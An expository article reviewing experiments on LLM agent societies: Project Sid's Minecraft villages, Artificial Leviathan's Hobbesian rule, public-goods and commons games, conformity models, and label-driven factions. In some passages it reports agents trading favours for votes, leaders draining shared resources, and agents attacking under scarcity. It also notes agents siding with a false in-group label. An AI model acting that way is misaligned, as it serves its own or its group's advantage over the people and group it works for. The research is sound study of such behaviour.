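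Citizens paid about 20% before the vote, even with influencers arguing against the tax. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the rate to 5–10% and payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax influencers had the opposite effect. When the constitution was frozen, payments stayed level whichever side the influencers took. Among agents without the social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose after the midpoint under both kinds of influencer. All three modules were missing at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

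The citizens handed over actual goods in tax. An agent that gathered nothing new and paid 20% five times would be left with about a third of its goods, compared with 62% if it paid 9%. The researchers had left out police and other enforcers, so the citizens did not pay because of any threat. Yang told Mitchell that they paid because the language model supplies the common sense that one should follow a law. The frozen runs support this explanation, because the citizens' payments followed the text of the constitution and not the opinions around them. A tax revolt would have been good evidence of a faction, but the citizens kept paying even when the tax was unpopular and nobody could vote it down.

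The new tax range of 5-10% in the constitution also clearly came from a prompt. The printed prompt for one anti-tax influencer, Thorin, reads: "You think 20% is incredibly high and that it should be around 5-10%." Thorin was also instructed to approach other agents, explain the benefits of lower taxes and encourage them to agree. His counterpart Lira was instructed to think the rate should be at least 25%.

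The range could have reached the law in two ways. Thorin and his allies may have persuaded the citizens, who then asked for a lower rate. But the influencers also sent comments to the election manager, who was prompted for amendments that reflected all opinions, so the range could have reached the ballot even if they had persuaded no one. The citizens still had to vote for it. The paper says that the citizens' comments and votes leaned towards the influencers' side, but there were no runs without influencers to show how they would have voted otherwise. The request for comments was also leading, since the citizens were asked what should change and what they thought limited them. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that details such as persona wording and how agents interact can dominate a simulation's results without being noticed, and this experiment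 is open to that problem at several points.

In each run, the citizens heard from three advocates of one position and none of the other, so they had no rival camp to join or oppose. The experiment shows that a seeded opinion can change what agents do through a ready-made voting system. Showing a coalition would require evidence that citizens who expected to gain from a change pooled their votes to get it, for example that those with the most to tax led the campaign for a lower rate.

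### Pastafarianism in six towns

The largest experiment that Ahn and colleagues analysed was a single run of two and a half hours with 500 agents. About 200 started in six towns of 33 agents each, and the rest started in the countryside. A language model wrote the agents' personalities, except for those of 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The priests all started in Meadowbrook, where they made up about three-fifths of the residents if the count of 33 includes them.

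The priests' zeal came from their prompts. In the printed example, Norman is "a passionate Pastafarian who is seeking to convert others". His prompt also describes him as someone who can't help inviting people to join, is good at linking the faith to their interests, and is determined to reach as many of them as possible.

The researchers tracked conversion by looking for words in the other agents' speech. They counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". The number of converts rose steadily and had not levelled off after two hours. The area in which agents could hear the message also grew as priests and converts travelled to other towns.

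This method is a reasonable way to trace how far a phrase has spread, but a poor measure of belief. An agent that refused to become a Pastafarian would count as a convert if it used the word in its refusal. Agents could move up from indirect to direct convert but never down, so the total could not fall even if everyone lost interest. There was also no run without priests to show how often agents mention pasta anyway. The model's training data presumably included text about the religion, so a newly invented one would have been a better test of what the agents learned from one another.

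The results also do not show whether converts treated one another differently from outsiders. If they shared food mainly with fellow Pastafarians or followed a priest's orders to their own disadvantage, the religion would be a faction, even though Altera had invented its founders. Shared vocabulary alone does not make it one. The priests had a common cause from the start, but the experimenters gave it to them.

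The same run produced what the paper calls cultural memes, or topics that became popular. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed the environment, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. Rural agents produced fewer memes per head than agents in towns. The differences between towns might be local cultures, but each town had only 33 agents, so a few with mischievous starting personalities could have made pranks popular. Rerunning the simulation with the personalities shuffled among the towns would test this. The researchers' list of memes includes the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings, both of which originated with the priests. It also includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", a habit of fixating on one resource, which the researchers describe as an error pattern.

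### The stories in the publicity

Altera announced the project in September 2024 with a video, whose stories reached more people than the paper did. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* reported the video's claim that the most active trader was a priest who bribed the townsfolk to convert. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* changed this to "crooked priests" and also mentioned alliances and a currency of gems. CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* added worlds led by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

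| Story | What Ahn and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 agents formed a civilisation | Runs of that size overloaded the server and made agents unresponsive at times, so the analysis of culture uses 500 |
| The agents collected 32% of all Minecraft items, five times the record for a single agent | A combined total for 49 agents of about a third of all items, in a test of individual skill where agents started too far apart to interact |
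| Priests bribed people to convert | Religious words in speech, but no count of priests' gifts or trades |
| Agents formed alliances | Feelings between pairs of agents |
| Agents voted in a democracy | Votes on amendments, in a system the researchers designed |

The bribery may have happened, since Altera ran many worlds that the paper does not cover. It would be more interesting than the number of converts, because a priest would be giving up something valuable to gain a follower. The printed traits don't mention bribery, but the example priest starts with 16 diamonds and an order to convert as many agents as possible. Any gifts he made would count as bribes only if he gave more to likely converts and withheld gifts from those who refused. The corrupt priest is also a stock character, so an agent might act like one even if the gifts converted nobody.

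Yang also told Mitchell about a day when Altera's chief technology officer entered a world and found torches all over the ground. The team traced them to agents who had reported some villagers missing. The mayor proposed a search party and told his son, a recent convert to Pastafarianism. The son combined the search with a priest's religious event and persuaded others to plant torches to guide the missing villagers home. Yang called this completely emergent, but then said that Altera had told the priest to spread his religion and the mayor to run the town. The agents apparently came up with the torch plan themselves, and they carried it out. This is a good example of agents coordinating, but one story isn't enough to tell whether believers were more likely to help than anyone else.

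The claim that the agents needed no help is also doubtful. Robophilosophy's *Human Stuff from AI Characters* quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article saying that, after a nudge from the prompts, they developed specialist roles "with no further inputs from their human creators". But in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Yang says that groups got stuck in endless polite agreement or chased impossible goals, and that his team had to add things to the society to keep it from collapsing. Altera had written in its launch post that one agent's failure to communicate could throw a whole group off course. In its example, a queen delegates tasks to managers, who pass them on to workers. This suggests that some of the hierarchies were part of the scenario.

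### What formed and what only spread

None of the experiments shows a faction forming. The role experiment offers the strongest evidence of agents organising themselves, because the division of work depended on their knowing what others were doing. In the tax and religion experiments, a seeded message spread among the agents, and in the tax experiment it also changed a law and what the agents paid. The 50-agent runs might contain opposed groups, but nobody can tell from averages.

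Project Sid does best on the check that compares agents' words with their actions, since citizens handed over goods and the chef gave away food. It does worse on the other three because the prompts supplied the influencers' cause and the priests' faith, no experiment changed the material rewards while keeping the wording fixed, and there is no randomised baseline for the spread of religion or the differences between towns. Ahn and colleagues accept part of this criticism, writing that their agents can work within existing social structures but lack strong drives of their own, such as survival or community, and that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how something like democracy would arise for the first time.

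### Later work in Minecraft

Altera moved on to office software. Players found its agents too independent, and Yang told BBC Science Focus that an agent would say it wanted to do its own thing, then run away. The company renamed itself Fundamental Research Labs and released Fairies, a general assistant, and Shortcut, which works in spreadsheets. It raised $33 million in 2025, according to Built In's *Fundamental Research Labs Secures $33M Series A for Developing AI Agents* (2025). Others have since run longer simulations, including *Emergence World* (2026), which lasted 15 days and mixed models from different companies.

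Newer models can divide work with much less prompting. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The instructions said that they were a team and should decide how to share the work, but named no roles. Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour, and another, auratian, replied with a different plan within a minute. They soon settled into roles: one scouted for food, one went for diamonds, one made tools and one prepared a portal. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

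This is better evidence of useful cooperation than the roles in Altera's villages, because the result could be checked in the game. Players who die in Minecraft come back to life but drop what they were carrying, and auratian once drowned with all 12 items the team needed to reach the dragon. Both auratian and janesick told the fourth player, bulicame, exactly where the items were and when they would vanish, and bulicame recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. The four players fit the definition of a coalition if none of them could have won alone, but Faldor and colleagues did not report a solo run for comparison. The players had no outsiders to exclude and no conflicting goals, so a faction was unlikely to form.

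Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes Civ50, the closest successor to Project Sid. Fifty agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft with the single goal of building a thriving civilisation. They set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and an agent called Ines approved requests for food. Another agent, Ada, became the leader without any prompt making her one, and other agents asked for her approval. Her name came first in the directory that the software gave to every agent, which made her the obvious candidate for all of them. Y Combinator attributes the hierarchy to that order. Running the world again with the names shuffled would show whether Ada led because of her place in the list.

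Civ50 also shows that agents' behaviour can follow payoffs only loosely. Of its 34 deaths, 22 came in the first night, and the agents then huddled in shelters and gave up many of their plans. Agents who died lost only the gear they were carrying and came back to life each time. Their caution may have been a sensible way to save equipment when supplies were short, but it is also how people behave in survival stories, where death is permanent.

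## Submission to a single ruler in Artificial Leviathan

The citizens of Project Sid paid their taxes although nobody could force them to. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a ruler would not keep the peace. They would be roughly equal, because even the weakest could kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. They would fight over goods, attack first out of fear and defend their reputations, and nobody would have much reason to farm land that a neighbour might seize. Promises would not help, because nobody could enforce them. Hobbes proposed that everyone agree to hand their power to a single sovereign, a person or an assembly, strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. They would do so to protect their lives and live more contentedly. He thought a conqueror could acquire the same authority if the defeated submitted to save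 their lives.

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents food, land and a way to rob one another, and the agents ended up under one ruler. The agents had no action for talking to one another, and the rules of their world made a single ruler the only stable outcome. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) nevertheless cites the result as a sign that agents can "spontaneously establish institutions through dialogue and experience".

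### The rules of the simulation

The society has nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now several generations old. Each starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats one unit of food a day. It has fixed scores for strength, aggressiveness and covetousness, and a memory of the last 30 events. Every day it starts one action:

- Farm: grow food on its own land.
- Trade: offer food or land to another agent, which can accept or reject the offer.
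- Rob: try to take food or land from another agent.
- Donate: give food or land away.

An agent that faces a robbery must resist or concede. If it resists, the program draws a winner at random, using a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in strength into a probability. The standard form is:

P(win) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the agent's advantage in strength. Two equally strong agents each win half the time, and an agent with an advantage of 2 wins about 88% of the time. A weak agent always has some chance of winning, but its odds against a given opponent never improve because strength stays the same for the whole run.

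If an agent concedes to a robber, the robber permanently becomes its superior. The superior may take any amount of the subordinate's land or food, and in return is supposed to protect it from other robbers. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all its subordinates pass to the new superior. Once every other agent has submitted to the same one, directly or through a chain of superiors, that agent is the sovereign, and Dai and colleagues call the society a commonwealth.

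### From robbery to peace

All four baseline runs ended with a sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues show in detail, robbery at first made up more than 60% of actions. The last independent agent submitted on day 21, after which farming and trade kept rising and robbery kept falling. Across 85 runs, including those with altered settings, robbery fell from 39.1% of all actions before the commonwealth to 3.7% after it, and resisted robberies fell from 31.2% to 1.0%.

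Dividing these figures shows that agents resisted about four robberies in five before the commonwealth and about one in four afterwards. Part of that drop occurred because subordinates cannot refuse a robbery by their superior. But robberies also became so rare that resisted robberies would have fallen to about 0.03 of actions even if agents had still resisted four in five. The main thing to explain is therefore why agents robbed less.

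Dai and colleagues also varied the settings, usually running each value three times. Memory had the clearest effect on how soon a ruler emerged. When agents could remember only one day, a single ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, and the paper also describes a failure to reach one. Societies of 5, 9 and 15 agents behaved much alike.

Another setting, top-p, limits how many of the most likely tokens the model can choose from. At 0.5, those tokens together hold half of the probability. Agents at 0.5 only robbed and resisted, so no ruler could emerge. When the output was very random, agents tried actions that did not exist, such as "party" and "inherit". Dai and colleagues originally called top-p "intelligence", but the latest version of the paper uses the better name "behavioral predictability".

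The top-p result fits poorly with a Hobbesian reading. Hobbes's people submit because they have thought about their situation and see no better way out. GPT-3.5's most likely response to a robbery was apparently to resist, and agents submitted only when the sampling settings allowed less likely responses. Dai and colleagues point out that the runs without submission may have been too short. This is possible, since submission might eventually become the most likely response for an agent that keeps losing.

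### Why the rules lead to one ruler

An agent is independent here if it has no superior, even if it has subordinates. All nine agents start out independent. Each time an independent agent concedes, the number of independent agents falls by one. That number can never rise, because subordinates cannot leave their superiors and superiors cannot release them. After eight concessions, only one independent agent is left.

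Five agents are enough to show how rival blocs merge. In this invented example, the letters in brackets are subordinates:

| Event | Blocs afterwards | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, E | 5 |
| B concedes to A | A (B), C, D, E | 4 |
| D concedes to C | A (B), C (D), E | 3 |
| E concedes to C | A (B), C (D, E) | 2 |
| A concedes to C | C (A, B, D, E) | 1 |

B ends up under C without having fought C or agreed to serve it. Fights depend on the strength of the two individuals, so C's two subordinates don't make it harder to beat. C could instead have conceded to A, and the smaller bloc would then have absorbed the larger.

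Under the rules, concessions are never undone, but they are not guaranteed to happen. As long as there is always some chance of another concession, the society will reach a single ruler if it runs for long enough. Even agents that act at random would get there, as a null model shows. Suppose each independent agent picks one of the four actions at random every day, always robs another independent agent when it robs, and gets a concession half the time. Each agent then has a one-in-eight chance of gaining a rival's submission each day. With nine independent agents, the first concession takes about 8/9 of a day on average, and with two left, the last takes about four days. The total is 8/9 + 8/8 + … + 8/2, or about 15 days, compared with the 21 days that the GPT-3.5 agents took to form a commonwealth in one run.

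Subordinates deal only with members of their own group because the prompt they receive after conceding forbids them to target anyone else. The blocs that exist before a single ruler emerges therefore resemble factions, but their members never choose their own side over the other. Coalitions are impossible because every action involves only one or two agents, so three weak agents cannot attack a strong one together. Hobbes thought such alliances were one reason nobody is safe in the state of nature.

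### What the prompts supplied

Under the rules, the model decides whether to rob, whom to rob and when to give in, and these decisions determine who rules and how soon. The prompts strongly influence all of these decisions.

The war of all against all in Artificial Leviathan came largely from the agents' instructions. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they were self-centred, suspicious of others and "not restrained by any ethical considerations", and that robbery, unlike farming, would raise their social position. They told any agent with less than one unit of food that "your next action will be to rob food". Yet a hungry agent had little need to rob. In one agent's memory printed in the paper, a day of farming produced 2.8 units, almost three days' food.

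In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents also gathered resources and could share with or attack one another, but they had no instructions to survive. They shared when resources were plentiful, but under extreme scarcity the larger models attacked in more than 80% of cases. Language-model agents can thus attack one another without prompts about glory, though in that study conflict depended on real shortage.

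The prompts scripted the decision to submit even more heavily. The robbery prompt instructed agents to weigh their desire for glory and chance of winning against their desire for peace. It also told them that they should concede only after losing many times to the same robber, and should not want to concede if they had never lost. This explains the effect of memory, because an agent that remembers only one day cannot count a long run of defeats. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is consistent with their prompts.

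The prompts also changed when an agent submitted. Free agents read that they did not trust people they did not know, but subordinates read that they were familiar with everyone in their group, that their superior protected their land, and that cheats would be punished. A subordinate could not act against its superior, and a superior gained no fame from robbing subordinates. Robbery was the only one of the four actions that could punish anyone, so agents may have become peaceful because they read that they were protected rather than because they actually were.

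Some of the peace seems to have come from the language model rather than from the rules in its prompt. With nine agents there are 72 possible pairs of robber and victim, and in 56 of them both are subordinates of the sovereign. The prompt limits a subordinate's targets to its own group but does not forbid it to rob them, and the punishments it describes apply only to robbers from outside and agents who cheat in trade. Subordinates still mostly stopped robbing one another.

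Reading that they belonged to a commonwealth was apparently enough to make subordinates peaceful, even without memories of the war. When Dai and colleagues erased an agent's memory whenever its role changed, the contrast between free agents and subordinates became sharper. Acceptance of trades after concession rose 1.54 times as much as it did in the baseline. If memories of the war had made subordinates peaceful, erasing those memories should have weakened the effect.

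Agents also appeared to respond to results. They attempted another robbery sooner after a victim conceded than after one resisted, a statistically significant difference. This is consistent with seeking advantage, but agents had also been prompted to rob more if robbery worked better than farming.

### The case for the result and how to test it

Dai and colleagues defend their result as "structurally Hobbesian", which is fair if it means that the society passes through Hobbes's stages of conflict, submission and peace. They also stress that the result was robust. The stages appeared in the same order when they varied aggressiveness, covetousness, strength and population, or drew the agents' traits from a different distribution. Most of these changes correlated only weakly with how agents behaved.

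This robustness does not help show that the agents chose a sovereign, because the experiments did not vary the submission rule. If the rule produces the single ruler, changing the agents' personalities should make little difference. *Artificial Institutions* (2026), a study of markets, shows how much rules can matter. Changing the rules of exchange while keeping the same agents and payoffs altered outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of models.

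The rule is also harsher than Hobbes's own theory. He held that subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them, while the simulation binds them forever. Four changes would make it a better test:

| Change | Result that would support Hobbes's account |
|---|---|
| Exit: a subordinate can leave on any day | Most stay with a ruler who protects them and leave one who does not |
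| Rebellion: subordinates can resist, alone or together | They obey a ruler who keeps the peace and rebel when their lives are in danger |
| Rival protectors: a subordinate can move to another superior | Agents gather under the best protector rather than the most successful robber |
| Neutral wording: no "glory", "commonwealth" or "superior" | Agents still submit, and robbery still falls |

Neutral wording would also make it harder for a model to recognise Hobbes's story and act it out. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) avoided that problem by using agents that had not been trained on text. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program updates its estimate of each action's value from the rewards it receives. Cooperation improved once the agents could take one another's learning into account and vote for a sovereign that changed their rewards. These agents could not have been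 acting out Hobbes's story, but Long had built the sovereign and the vote into the game.

### Whether newer models need a ruler

Later experiments have made some of these changes in other games, though none is a direct replication. Several test Hobbes's claim that promises are worthless without force.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) puts five agents in a public goods game. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put in a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so each token contributed returns only 0.32 to the giver, and a selfish agent would contribute nothing. Without a manager or any communication, agents contributed something 59% of the time. When they could talk in public, this rose to 92%, even though nobody could punish them, and Grok 3 went from 4.5% to 95%. For these models, communication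 alone produced most of the cooperation that Hobbes thought required the threat of force.

Seyedin and colleagues attribute the rise in Grok 3's cooperation from 16% to 100% to managers who could fine free riders. But the groups with managers could also talk, while the baseline groups could not, so much of the gain may have come from communication. Their mixed groups allow a fairer comparison because all of them could talk. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included Qwen Plus, the least cooperative model, but by only 0.5 points in the group without it. Managers therefore helped mainly in groups with a persistent free rider.

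A ruler can also undermine cooperation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw money from a shared pool that doubled after each round, up to a limit of $120. When all four had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. Borah then made one agent a king, who moved last and could take everything that was left. With a king, only GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run, while GPT-5 went from succeeding in every run to failing in every run.

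Hobbes expected a monarch to look after his subjects because his wealth depended on theirs. Borah's kings had the same incentive and often ignored it. In a separate test, the models chose the sustainable strategy over an immediate grab 92% to 96% of the time, so misunderstanding the payoffs probably doesn't explain why they failed as kings. But these kings had nothing to protect their subjects from, so the experiment tests the danger of unlimited power but not its benefits.

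Borah also tried neutral wording, replacing "king" and "peasant" with labels such as "Agent D" and "Agent A". GPT-4o-mini still ruined the pool in all five runs, with the leader taking 98.3% of what remained, and GPT-4o still preserved it in all five. The leader's power to take everything mattered, rather than the word "king". This does not necessarily contradict the finding that a story can strongly affect what an agent investigates, because Borah changed only the labels in a game with explicit payoffs. The prompts in Artificial Leviathan contain a theory of human motives, which is much harder to neutralise than a label.

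### Rulers that agents can choose or remove

Agents may not replace their leader even when they have the chance. Seyedin and colleagues held elections every five rounds, and groups running on a single model kept their first elected manager through all 27 opportunities to remove one. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 8.3% of elections. Random voting would have removed managers far more often, so the agents clearly favoured the incumbent. They could have been deferring to the manager, but they may also have been content, since cooperation was usually high and the candidates in a single-model group were much the same. A better test would start with a manager that fines cooperators and rewards itself, and check whether the group votes it out.

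The same elections produced better evidence of agents seeking advantage. When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus offered private deals. When it paid five tokens a round, both offered more, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also began offering them, often trading favours for votes. Only GPT-4o offered none. The salary changed the payoff but not the basic game, and the agents responded as people seeking a valuable office might. Trading favours for votes is a way to build a coalition, but the number of offers does not show how many voters kept their side of the bargain.

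Leadership can be useful even without submission. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed policies for managing a shared resource, with a new election in every cycle. The winner's policy guided the others, but each agent still chose privately how much to harvest. Elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and its survival time by 128.6%. Voters most often chose leaders who had been given personas concerned with the group's reward. The experimenters supplied those personas and the office of leader, but voters could choose another candidate in the next cycle, which the subordinate agents in *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai and colleagues) could not do.

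In *MASS* (2026), a simulation of state formation, leaders began to appear only when a setting called conflict elasticity reached 0.86, and became stable above 0.97. This result is more informative than the single ruler in every baseline run of *Artificial Leviathan*, because the same simulated world could end with or without leaders.

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used no submission rule. They placed two six-agent families and six unrelated agents in a farming society for 30 rounds, and measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. Authority was concentrated within the families. When all agents had similar skills, 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, compared with about 24% if agents had chosen recipients at random. This is closer to factions than anything in Artificial Leviathan, although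 the experimenters supplied the families and the software had agents deliberate in communities based on how close they felt to one another. The measure of authority is also partly circular, since an agent that makes more proposals has more chances to have one adopted.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives agents the most freedom to make their own rules. Five agents share a fishery, write proposed laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can fine agents, move resources between them or expel a member. When the fishery could not support everyone, agents wrote laws that would have saved the group by expelling someone, then rejected those laws in the vote. Whether such a law passed depended on when the expulsion would take effect and whether the ballot named the agent to be expelled. Those details would matter both to an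 agent worried about its own place and to one playing a decent colleague who does not want to condemn anyone by name.

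## Experiments on what splits a group of agents

A full simulation contains dozens of small details, such as the wording of a ballot, and any of them might explain why a group divides. Some researchers have therefore built much simpler simulations where they can change one thing at a time. They have varied the number of agents, the labels agents read about one another, and the size of a bloc whose members never change their views.

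### The pull of the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either. Half the agents start with option k and half with option z. The program picks an agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, each with a random name and its current option. In the prompt, the others are described as "all your friends", and the agent has to say which opinion it wants to support. Its answer then appears on the list that the next agent reads. The agents have no memory and aren't shown their own current option. The program also keeps swapping the names of the options, because models favour some words over others, such as "yes", which they strongly prefer to "no".

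The state of the group is m, the number of agents on the first side minus the number on the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. The probability that an agent picks the first option is roughly:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to join either side, and if β is very large, it almost always joins the larger one. In a group split 30 to 20, m is 0.2, so an agent joins the larger side about 60% of the time if β is 1 and 77% of the time if β is 3. In groups of 50, the formula fitted nine of the ten models tested. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against narrow majorities.

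Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which every atom tends to line up with the average of the rest, and that model has two thresholds. One is at β = 1. The group hovers around an even split when β is below 1, but above 1 one side grows until m settles where m = tanh(βm). For β = 1.2, that is a split of about 83% to 17%.

Unanimity needs a stronger pull. Even when almost everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Once that number falls to about one, chance soon produces a moment with none. Setting it equal to one gives the second threshold:

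β ≈ ½ ln N

A group of 30 therefore needs a β of about 1.7 to reach unanimity, a group of 150 about 2.5 and a group of 1,000 about 3.5. For most models, β fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which a model's β equals the β needed for unanimity. Above that size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially with the number of agents.

De Marzo and colleagues estimate the critical size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well short of its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. They compare these figures with Dunbar's number, which estimates that informal human groups can hold together up to about 200 people. Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The relationship is loose, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4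 Turbo but has less than a tenth of its critical size. These models are now old, and if the trend has continued, current ones should be able to agree in much larger groups.

### How 150 agents became many small groups

One run started with a society of 150 Llama 3 70B agents, five times the model's critical size, and put them through a series of decisions. In each decision, every agent answered about ten times. If the agents still disagreed, the program split them up by answer and gave each group a new decision. A group that agreed on two decisions in a row counted as stable. Over ten iterations, the society broke into smaller and smaller groups until all were stable. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

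The program separated the agents, who did not decide to part, though the result looks like a society splitting into factions. One dissenter among 150 was enough to trigger a split. The members of a new group had only their last answer in common, and they could not remember it.

Under a null model in which every agent tosses a coin, the procedure would still break up a group of 150. It would stop only when each part had a handful of agents, few enough for all the coins to match at some point during a decision. A group of 25 would almost never agree by tossing coins, so the Llama agents must have been following one another to some extent. The run therefore shows a limit on the size of group that can agree, but the procedure's rule made the splits.

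The experiment is better evidence of how a model responds to an opinion poll than of how agents behave in groups. Each answer changes what later agents read, so the agents do influence one another, but it is debatable whether reading a list of opinions is real interaction. The agents never argue, bargain or choose whom to listen to, and without memory they can't defend a position or hold a grudge. All 150 are the same model answering the same kind of question, so once researchers know its response curve, they can simulate the whole society with a short program that draws random numbers.

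Models do seem to treat the poll as more than a list to count, though. De Marzo and colleagues also asked them for the most frequent letter in a nearly even list of 501. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, although it was much worse than they were at following a majority of "friends". Inability to count therefore doesn't explain why its groups failed to agree. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the social nature of the prompt, but it could also arise because only the counting task has a right answer. A model asked which opinion it "wants" to support has no obvious reason to pick the more popular one. With two of five versions of the prompt, Llama 3 70B, the model in the 150-agent run, produced a very different curve, which the formula did not fit well. Its critical size of 30 may therefore hold only for some wordings.

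In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used nine newer models and 100 pairs of mostly meaningful opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism". They added a term h for the model's own leaning:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

When 50 Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, the group stayed there in nearly every run. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the agents moved to renewable energy from every starting point. Agents that run on the same model share the same leaning, so a population of them tends to end up on one side of a political question rather than splitting into two parties.

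The follow-up also weakens the case for a general critical size. In tests with three of the models, the majority's influence held steady or grew, rather than fading, as the group went from 20 to 500 agents.

Neither version of the formula allows for two lasting camps. Agents on both sides read almost the same list, so they are about equally likely to pick a given option next. If the pull is strong, one camp absorbs the other, and if it is weak, agents drift back and forth. Camps could last if agents knew who was on their own side and gave those agents more weight.

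### Labels that divide a group

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave agents that knowledge but no personas or private goals. They built groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents from three, four and five families of open-weight models, drawn from Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. Each group succeeded or failed as a whole.

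The agents played two games. In Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader every round and sends its vote, with a short message, to two agents of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate wins at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another. An agent leaves if about two-thirds of the remaining agents vote to remove it, and the group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size in time.

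The games and payoffs stayed the same while the labels changed:

- Unlabelled agents saw only numbered names, such as agent_3.
- Labelled agents saw their own model family and everyone else's.
- Mislabelled agents saw a false family for themselves and for every other agent.
- In the colour versions, a word such as "teal" or "coral" replaced each family name. The colours either matched the underlying models or cut across them.

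To look for groups, Del Giudice and colleagues built a network from how often an agent's next vote matched the vote that another agent had just sent it. They used the Louvain algorithm to find communities in this network, then compared the communities with the agents' labels using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 if the two overlap no more than by chance and 1 if they are identical. They reported a faction only if agents with the same label also agreed with one another more than expected by chance in a permutation test. They ran each setting 50 times.

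| What the communities are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| True families, unlabelled agents | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families, labelled agents | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False labels, mislabelled agents | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| True families, mislabelled agents | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

Agents grouped by model only when they had labels, and when the labels were false they mostly grouped by label. The highest scores for true families in the last row come from groups of four, three and two agents. In groups of those sizes, giving everyone a false label always gives all members of one family the same label, so the division by label overlaps with the division by family.

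Agents also split by colour, so the reputation of names such as GPT cannot be the only cause. In one set of Exclusion games, there were three colours, each given to three agents from a mix of models. The communities matched the colours almost perfectly, with a score of 0.95, and did not match the models at all.

The agents could not easily have detected a false label. When asked which model family they belonged to, models without a label answered correctly 35% of the time, while models with a false label repeated it 78% of the time. In one election with false labels, a Qwen model whose prompt called it a GPT agent wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence", then switched its vote to a GPT candidate and urged another supposed GPT agent to do the same.

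Labels made the groups worse at their tasks. These are averages for unlabelled and labelled groups, with failed runs counted at the full number of rounds:

| Game and number of agents | Success | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91,000 → 161,000 |
| Leader Election, 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Leader Election, 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216,000 → 403,000 |
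| Exclusion, 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166,000 → 227,000 |
| Exclusion, 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| Exclusion, 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |

Across the two games, labelled groups used on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. The success rate fell from 96% to 81%, not counting the 25-agent Exclusion games, which hardly any group won.

### Loyalty, survival or a convenient list

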